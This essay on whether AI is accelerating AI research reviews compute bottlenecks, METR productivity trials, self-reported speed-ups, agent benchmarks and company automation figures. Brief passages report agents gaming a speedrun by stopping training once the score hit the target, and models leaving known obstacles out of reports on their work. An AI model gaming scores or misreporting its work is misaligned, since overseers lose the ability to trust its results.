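Experiments are a large input. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research, artificial training data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

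The OpenAI figure relies partly on projections that the company showed to investors. It also measures money rather than computation, and the two differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. A large share of spending doesn't prove that experiments are a bottleneck either, because a company that buys many experiments while they are affordable may still find ways to manage with fewer.

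People who expect a software explosion usually argue that AI researchers would think harder about each experiment and run only the most promising ones. If 99 experiments in 100 currently teach researchers nothing, better choices could make the same chips up to 100 times as productive. But this gain has a limit, because even a perfect researcher has to run the experiments that matter.

Researchers can also test ideas on small models. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model predicts the result accurately, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. Whitfill and Wu point out that this fixed advantage does not change whether the loop sustains itself. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep learning to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments.

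A third possibility is that better software lets the same chips do more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, although some of the difference may come from chips better suited to the work. Better software clearly helps a company run more AI researchers, but it helps less with experiments if the company wants to test ideas at full size. A company with enough chips for ten full-size training runs can still do only ten after its methods become twice as efficient, though each run now produces a better model. It can do twenty only if models no better than the old ones are adequate for testing.

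Some forecasts of very rapid progress already assume that a lot of compute goes to experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the leading company using 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments.

### Methods that work only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide to methods whose advantage appears only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important advances may be of this kind. An earlier study had estimated that the algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed.

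Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements gave the same modest benefit at every size they tested, with a combined gain of less than tenfold. One of two exceptions was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a gain of about 350-fold.

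The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which they estimate gave a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Of the 3,360-fold gain they could account for, these two changes made up 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, progress in software depends partly on progress in hardware. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. Its algorithms will seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the past gains that economists credit to research would therefore have stopped if companies had stopped buying chips. Estimates of the return to research that ignore this will be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

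Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way to reach this finding. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a commercial model. They acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, and their study doesn't cover the recent advances in reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were scaling up. A company that doubles its compute every few months has little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. If its compute stopped growing, it might start looking, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, so past progress may understate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. But the academic example is also slight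 evidence against it, because many academics had small budgets throughout the period and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models were still modest.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

People can also be a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do eventually hold up the research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

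In his formula, the tasks that still need people limit total research effort. He uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to improvements in capability and in efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. He gets 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He cautions against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

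The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. This is crude, since deciding which experiment to run might take an expert ten minutes and still be very hard for AI. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run short of chips.

### Waiting for training runs

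Some delays remain no matter how many researchers a company has, which limits how short the generation time can get. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, lasted between 90 and 165 days. If a company spends 60 days planning a model and 120 days training it, AI researchers who could plan instantly would shorten the cycle from 180 days to 120, so the company would produce new models only one and a half times as often.

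Since 2020, frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods, so the faster these improve, the less a long run is worth. Faster AI progress might therefore push companies towards shorter runs. They could also use efficiency gains to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time.

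### Data, chips, power and money

Experts disagree about whether data will run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that better algorithms get more out of the same data. Filtering low-quality text out of web pages probably gives only a one-time gain. AI can help create practice tasks for later training, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it can't invent reliable records of how patients respond to a new drug.

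New chips are outside the software loop, but they matter if labour and compute are complements or if the best methods need scale. Their supply is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

Companies also need electricity to run the chips and places to put them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Such cancellations would slow a loop that depended on new hardware, but companies would keep the chips they already have.

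Money may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, roughly an eighth of the present US economy. Much of the money still comes from investors. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. If investors lost confidence, the growth in chips could slow within a year or two, long before physical limits mattered.

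### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if none of these shortages stops the loop, the loop may speed up only narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast these with broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the wider economy.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in seven. The first doubling makes AI 20 per cent better at negotiating contracts, the second 10 per cent and the third 5 per cent. Although algorithms are improving faster, progress in negotiation has slowed from about 1.7 per cent a month to 0.7. Whether broad capabilities accelerate therefore depends on how much each successive doubling of efficiency improves them.

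Narrow capabilities have an advantage because their results are often easy to check. A computer can time a program thousands of times a day and keep every change that makes it faster, while a negotiator may wait months for a result and still not know whether a different approach would have worked better.

Narrow and broad capabilities are not cleanly separated. A narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its release, and either would help with almost everything. But finding such a method may itself take judgement that narrow systems lack, in which case weak broad capabilities would eventually hold back the loop as well.

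### Growth spurts

Some parts of AI research are also easier to check than others. A short test can show whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but judging a new model design may require a long training run. AI will probably speed up the easily checked work first, which would produce a burst of progress that ends when the remaining work becomes the bottleneck.

The size of a spurt depends on the share of compute that AI does not reduce. If AI can eliminate nearly all the compute used by processes that account for 90 per cent of the total, the remaining 10 per cent limits the overall gain to tenfold, and if those processes account for 99 per cent, the limit is a hundredfold. The computation needed to match GPT-2 has halved about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years and a hundredfold gain about five.

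After a spurt, AI might learn to improve the remaining parts and start another. In the first few months, a spurt would be very hard to tell from self-sustaining acceleration.

### How high the ceilings might be

An explosion also ends if there is nothing left to improve. Ord gives a simple equation for growth that approaches a ceiling, M:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/M

The ceiling lowers the growth rate by 1 per cent when A is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, by 10 per cent when A is at a tenth of it, and by half when A is at half. If AI follows a curve like this, we can infer very little from today's growth about a ceiling more than ten times the present level.

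The physical limits on computing seem to be far above what one human brain can do. Denain and Wu give the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip as about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the low end of the range Restrepo cites for a brain. Companies already train models on tens of thousands of similar chips at once. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A chip that draws 700 watts at that speed uses over 200 million times that much energy per operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is much smaller than that, but probably still large.

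Particular methods can have much lower limits. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Z.ai used between 15 and 35 per cent of their chips' peak speed in the main stage of training. On that assumption, software that ran the chips at peak speed would make training only about three to seven times as fast. A model's accuracy at predicting text is also limited, because what people have already written never fully determines what they write next.

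The limit on how efficiently a system can learn is harder to estimate. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, so a person would learn with a tenth to a fiftieth of the computation. But if a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of Restrepo's range, a person uses about 20 to 100 times as much as GPT-4o. The difference in data is clearer, because an adult has heard or read well under a billion words, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Even allowing for what evolution built into the brain, there seems to be a lot of room for AI to learn from fewer examples.

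There is no obvious reason for any of these ceilings to be at human level. Evolution had to build a brain that could pass through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. The gap between human level and the ceiling probably varies by task. Nobody can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, but chess programs are far better than any human player. AI might level off near the best human experts in skills it can learn only from human examples and human judgement. Where a computer can check the answer, AI can learn from its own attempts, so it isn't limited in this way by the skill of its human teachers.

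## Controlled tests of how far AI speeds up AI research

Even with enough chips and data, the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI helps researchers. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. The best-known trials, from METR, cover ordinary software development, which is a large part of AI research but not all of it.

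### METR's trials of software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers completed 246 tasks on established open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

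The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. These developers knew their code extremely well, which probably left AI less to contribute, and the tools they used are now long out of date. The misjudgement of about 40 percentage points matters more today, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own speed.

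METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time returning developers took on tasks by 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The estimated reduction for new developers was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, and both intervals include zero.

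METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

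Withholding a few tasks can greatly change the result. For example, ten tasks might each take ten hours by hand. If AI shortens eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to two hours each, it saves 20 per cent of the total time. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will show a saving of only 5 per cent.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made their hours hard to count. METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

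An outside re-analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some support to the concern about missing tasks. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks suited AI, even if they were poor at judging how much time it saved.

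### How much faster people think they are

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times. Three differently worded questions about value gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can increase the speed of research more than its value, because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher normally spends five days on an important analysis. With AI she finishes it in four, and spends the fifth building a data display that would have taken ten days without AI. She has done fifteen days' work in five, a threefold speedup. But if the display is only as useful as one ordinary day's work, the value of her week's work has risen by only 20 per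 cent.

Even the estimates of value may be unreliable. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Looking back to March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial in that period found a slowdown, though it studied different people and measured time rather than value.

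Staff at Anthropic have reported larger gains. In a poll on the company's internal chat system, 130 people put the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model were reporting about twelve times, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR regarded the October answers as very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

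The table converts the trial results into speeds so they are easier to compare with the self-reports. A value of 1 means AI made no difference.

| Evidence | Period | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, 16 developers | February to June 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Trial, 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Trial, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
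| Survey of 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | 3 |
| Anthropic staff on Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 4 |
| Anthropic staff on the best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 |

Better models explain some of the rise down the table, but the figures also change from measurements to opinions after the third row, and nobody knows how to correct the opinions. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would mean that work takes 75 per cent less time. If they were wrong by the same 40 percentage points as the developers in early 2025, the true saving would be about 35 per cent, or a speed-up of 1.5 times. If they overstated their speed by the same ratio as those developers, the true speed-up would be about 2.7 times. The choice of correction also affects estimates of the feedback loop's strength, which Cunningham and colleagues based on such reports.

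### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate figure for coding speed would not give the speed of research, because researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret results. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa converted one into the other with this formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's total uplift, β (beta) is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. σ is the elasticity of substitution, as in the comparison of labour and chips, but here it is between coding and other work.

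If coding took a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the uplift depends heavily on σ:

- At σ = 0, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the researcher gets 1.4 times as much done.
- At σ = 1, where the formula reduces to g^β, the researcher gets twice as much done.
- At σ = 2, more code can make up for less of the other work, and the researcher gets 3.3 times as much done.

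Kwa applied this reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that the uplift from coding agents alone was plausibly more than twofold. This estimate depends on the extra code being as useful as the old code. It will be too high if researchers now write many programs they would not have bothered with before, as in the data display example.

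### Large gains on loose code, small gains on tight code

Trials with people become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI. Researchers can instead let AI work alone on a problem that a computer can score. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

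This is remarkable progress in under a year, but a program can become 52 times as fast only if it started out at least 52 times slower than necessary. AI companies have already put a lot of work into optimizing the code for their most expensive training runs, so that code should have much less room for speedup.

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on code that had very little room left for improvement. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their inventions have spread well beyond the contest. Several large models, for example, have been trained with Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights.

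METR defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers wages for people, and model use and chips for agents.

METR calculated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour at $150 an hour, for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Most of the time goes on ideas that fail. One contributor recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before he found the improvement behind a single record.

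METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days, with access to 32 chips. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up in a careful re-run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 and Opus 4.8's was $3,300. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4 per cent.

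The horizons are sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents' improvements don't depend on this estimate, and they are small compared with what people have achieved in the contest with about $250,000 worth of labour.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to accept. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs. But he described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it wouldn't help much with other models. Some of it was closer to cheating, such as stopping the training as soon as the score happened to reach the target.

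METR lists several reasons why agents might do better elsewhere. Its set-up encouraged them to run many wasteful experiments, which used 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs, and the starting code already included some improvements found by AI. The test also left out people who use AI as an assistant. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the study did not include newer models, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. But developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

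The contest's human record is also slightly unusual, because the research did not measurably get harder as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Each further 1 per cent reduction took about the same amount of labour. The two contributors said that ideas were becoming scarcer but that their own tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that the labour required would stay so steady over a wider range.

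### Apple-picking

Even if an agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000, a company can't get ten times the gain by running it ten times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

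Apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Both kinds of spending reduce the number of low apples, but only spending on people reduces the number of high ones.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 30 of them low, and each week people pick a tenth of the apples that are left. A robot that picks all the low apples does what would take people about three and a half weeks, but a second robot would have nothing left to reach. If people had picked the 30 apples instead, they would have taken some from every height. That would also leave 70 apples, 49 high and 21 low enough for a robot to reach.

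This would explain why agents did so much better on Anthropic's task than in the speedrun. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy falls between the two. Over two days, his agent tried about 700 changes to a program he had already worked on, kept about 20, and made training about 11 per cent faster. The models and budgets differed, so the comparison is only rough. In a separate essay, *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) observes that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, as one would expect if their reach were limited.

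Small gains can still be worth a lot to a large company. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that found a better way to schedule computing jobs and recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute. They roughly estimate that an agent in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

In most growth models, better AI raises the rate of progress for as long as it is in use. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the human rate until more capable agents arrive. Since companies release new AI models every few months, the jumps could look like steady acceleration.

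The model allows for an intelligence explosion. If the improvements one generation finds make the next capable enough to find even more, the process sustains itself without people. Whether this happens depends on how many simple improvements remain undiscovered at each level of capability. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer in pretraining, where a test can be slow and expensive, than in the software around a finished AI model.

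The model also leaves out the fresh set of easy improvements that a human researcher's new idea can create, as when a new kind of network needs its settings tuned from scratch. AI assistants also help people reach harder improvements sooner, which the model counts as human work.

*Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark from November, suggests that recent agents do not always run out of improvements quickly. It had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 optimise the software that AI systems run on, and compared one long run with the best of two or four short runs that used the same total chip time. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. On small, self-contained routines, four short runs did about as well as one long one.

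Agents on the larger problems were therefore building on their earlier work, which repeated short attempts could not replace. This doesn't contradict the apple-picking model, because larger systems may have more easy improvements to find. The comparison covered only different ways of using agents, so it doesn't show at what budget people would overtake them.

### Research without a score

A timer can measure whether code runs faster, but most research questions have no such measure. Even in programming, work that passes automatic tests can still be unacceptable. According to METR's research notes, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and were written by recent AI agents.

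In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Two case studies are too few to generalize from, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents' difficulty lay outside writing and running code, the part of research that most benchmarks test.

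Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where the work includes collecting data and writing research reports. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. A model can fail this standard and still save an employee many hours, so the result is better evidence about whether models can replace researchers than about how much they speed researchers up.

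### A trial that compares two models

Because developers are reluctant to work without AI, METR has since tried giving everyone AI and randomising the model. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants all had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning program, which further trains an existing model.

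In a METR pilot study, participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not withhold the work that suited AI best. METR published the study as a research note, which receives less review than its full reports. The study timed only active human work, so participants may have used very different amounts of computing power.

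This comparison is more relevant to the theory of self-improvement than any comparison with working by hand, because the loop depends on how much each new model adds to the one before. A 1.8-fold improvement across all AI research would meet the threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, provided the two models were no more than about four points apart. If they were ten points apart, the improvement would be only 6 per cent per point. But the pilot covered one easily scored task, the kind AI does best, and the gain on other research could be much smaller.

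Nobody has published a randomised test of how much a more capable model adds to whole research projects, from choosing the question to convincing other researchers of the answer. An AI company could run one by randomly assigning teams either its newest model or the previous one for three months, with equal access to chips. Researchers who didn't know which model each team had used could judge the results.

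Such a trial would need many teams, because projects vary so much that one lucky idea could outweigh the effect of the model. The teams would also have to avoid sharing methods and code, which is difficult inside one company. About half of them would have to give up the newest model for three months, but some developers were unwilling to give up AI for half their tasks.

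## What AI companies' own records and capability trends show

Nobody has published a trial of that kind, but AI companies keep records of what their systems do every day. These records cover real research over many months, which no experiment has done. They are harder to interpret than an experiment's results, because the company decides what to count and many things change at once.

### The share of the work that AI does

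In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its shared software in May. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

This figure counts all code equally, whether it draws a chart or changes how a model learns. We also can't tell much about speed from it without knowing the total. Anthropic said it merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021 to 2024. If Claude wrote 87 per cent of that, people were still writing about as much code themselves as before, and Claude's code was additional. Researchers at METR disagree about how much to infer from this, and not all of them accept Thomas Kwa's estimate that researchers' output more than doubled.

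In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level Anthropic labels AL4. This share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model might rate a similar model's work generously, so the 26 per cent figure could be much too high, but generosity alone seems unlikely to explain such a steep rise in six months.

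Suppose the 26 per cent refers to hours of work, and Claude now does that work without using any human time. If people did the other 74 per cent as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (100 divided by 74). A much larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. These tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. Agents that need this help can still save researchers a lot of time, but they are some way from running a project.

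OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety document dated 17 November 2026, has a section on the evaluations OpenAI used to judge whether its new models had reached "High" capability in AI self-improvement. According to the result quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the threshold, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The wording leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

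In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these ratings, OpenAI defined "High" as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The level above it, "Critical", required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If those definitions still applied in November 2026, OpenAI was claiming a large increase in engineering help but not a self-sustaining loop.

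OpenAI reports in the same card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. If a company counts a task as finished because the agent reported it finished, its automation figures may become less reliable as agents take on more of the work.

### A steeper trend since 2024

Capability scores avoid some of these problems because outsiders can test any model that a company releases. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, scores should eventually rise faster.

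Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful public test of that question. In April, Epoch AI took four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit, mainly those from the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. Predicting later scores is a much harder test than fitting earlier ones, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data.

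Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration on that measure means the doubling time became shorter. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

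Two straight lines suggest that the pace changed once, whereas a self-sustaining loop should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. The data can't rule out a steepening line, because several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures almost as well.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills without such checks.

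Later ECI scores continue the faster trend. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, or about nine points a year. It then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly sixteen points a year. Rates calculated from two models are sensitive to each model's score. If Astra had scored two points less, the second rate would have been under fourteen. Epoch AI's fitted trends are steadier. Epoch estimated about fifteen points a year since April 2024 using data up to December 2025, and fourteen a year since September 2024 using data up to September 2026. Public models therefore kept improving quickly through most of 2026 but did not clearly speed up again.

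### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons have risen even more steeply. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine three sets of tasks to cover the whole range of models. The easiest tasks were single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, and the hardest included research problems that experts could spend a full eight hours on.

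METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It had noticed signs of faster growth from 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on its January 2026 update, these signs rested on only six data points. The update added longer tasks and more models, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by Anthropic and by the UK's AI Security Institute were nearer four months, or about eightfold a year.

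The measure worked less well as models approached the longest tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a first time-horizon estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper bound of over 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data. The estimate rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes on the updated tasks. In March METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The required success rate affects the estimate even more. Opus 4.5's horizon was just 27 minutes at 80 per cent success, rather than the 50 per cent used for the longer estimates. A company can't leave an agent alone with five-hour jobs if it fails half of them, unless the company can easily tell which ones failed.

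By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons had kept doubling every four months from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February, they would have reached 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days, by October. These tasks can't show whether that happened, so the measure with the clearest acceleration stopped being informative in the year when companies reported the most automation.

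### Other reasons for faster progress

The faster progress that Epoch AI found could have several causes. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and over the same few months companies also let models use more compute per answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked. These ideas came mainly from people. AI may have helped to carry them out, but the trend isn't evidence that it did, because it would look the same if AI hadn't helped.

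In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd counts the jump to Mythos as a possible sign of acceleration but points out that it is a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat, could also explain the jump.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because researchers use a model more as it improves. The share of code that AI writes would then rise alongside capability scores even if the extra code contributed nothing to the next model. Crediting AI with the speed-up requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without it.

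Release dates can also mislead outsiders. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. A company that delays releases will look slower from outside than it is, and will then seem to speed up if it stops delaying them. An investigator with access to internal models and training records can at least avoid this problem.

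### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had that access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

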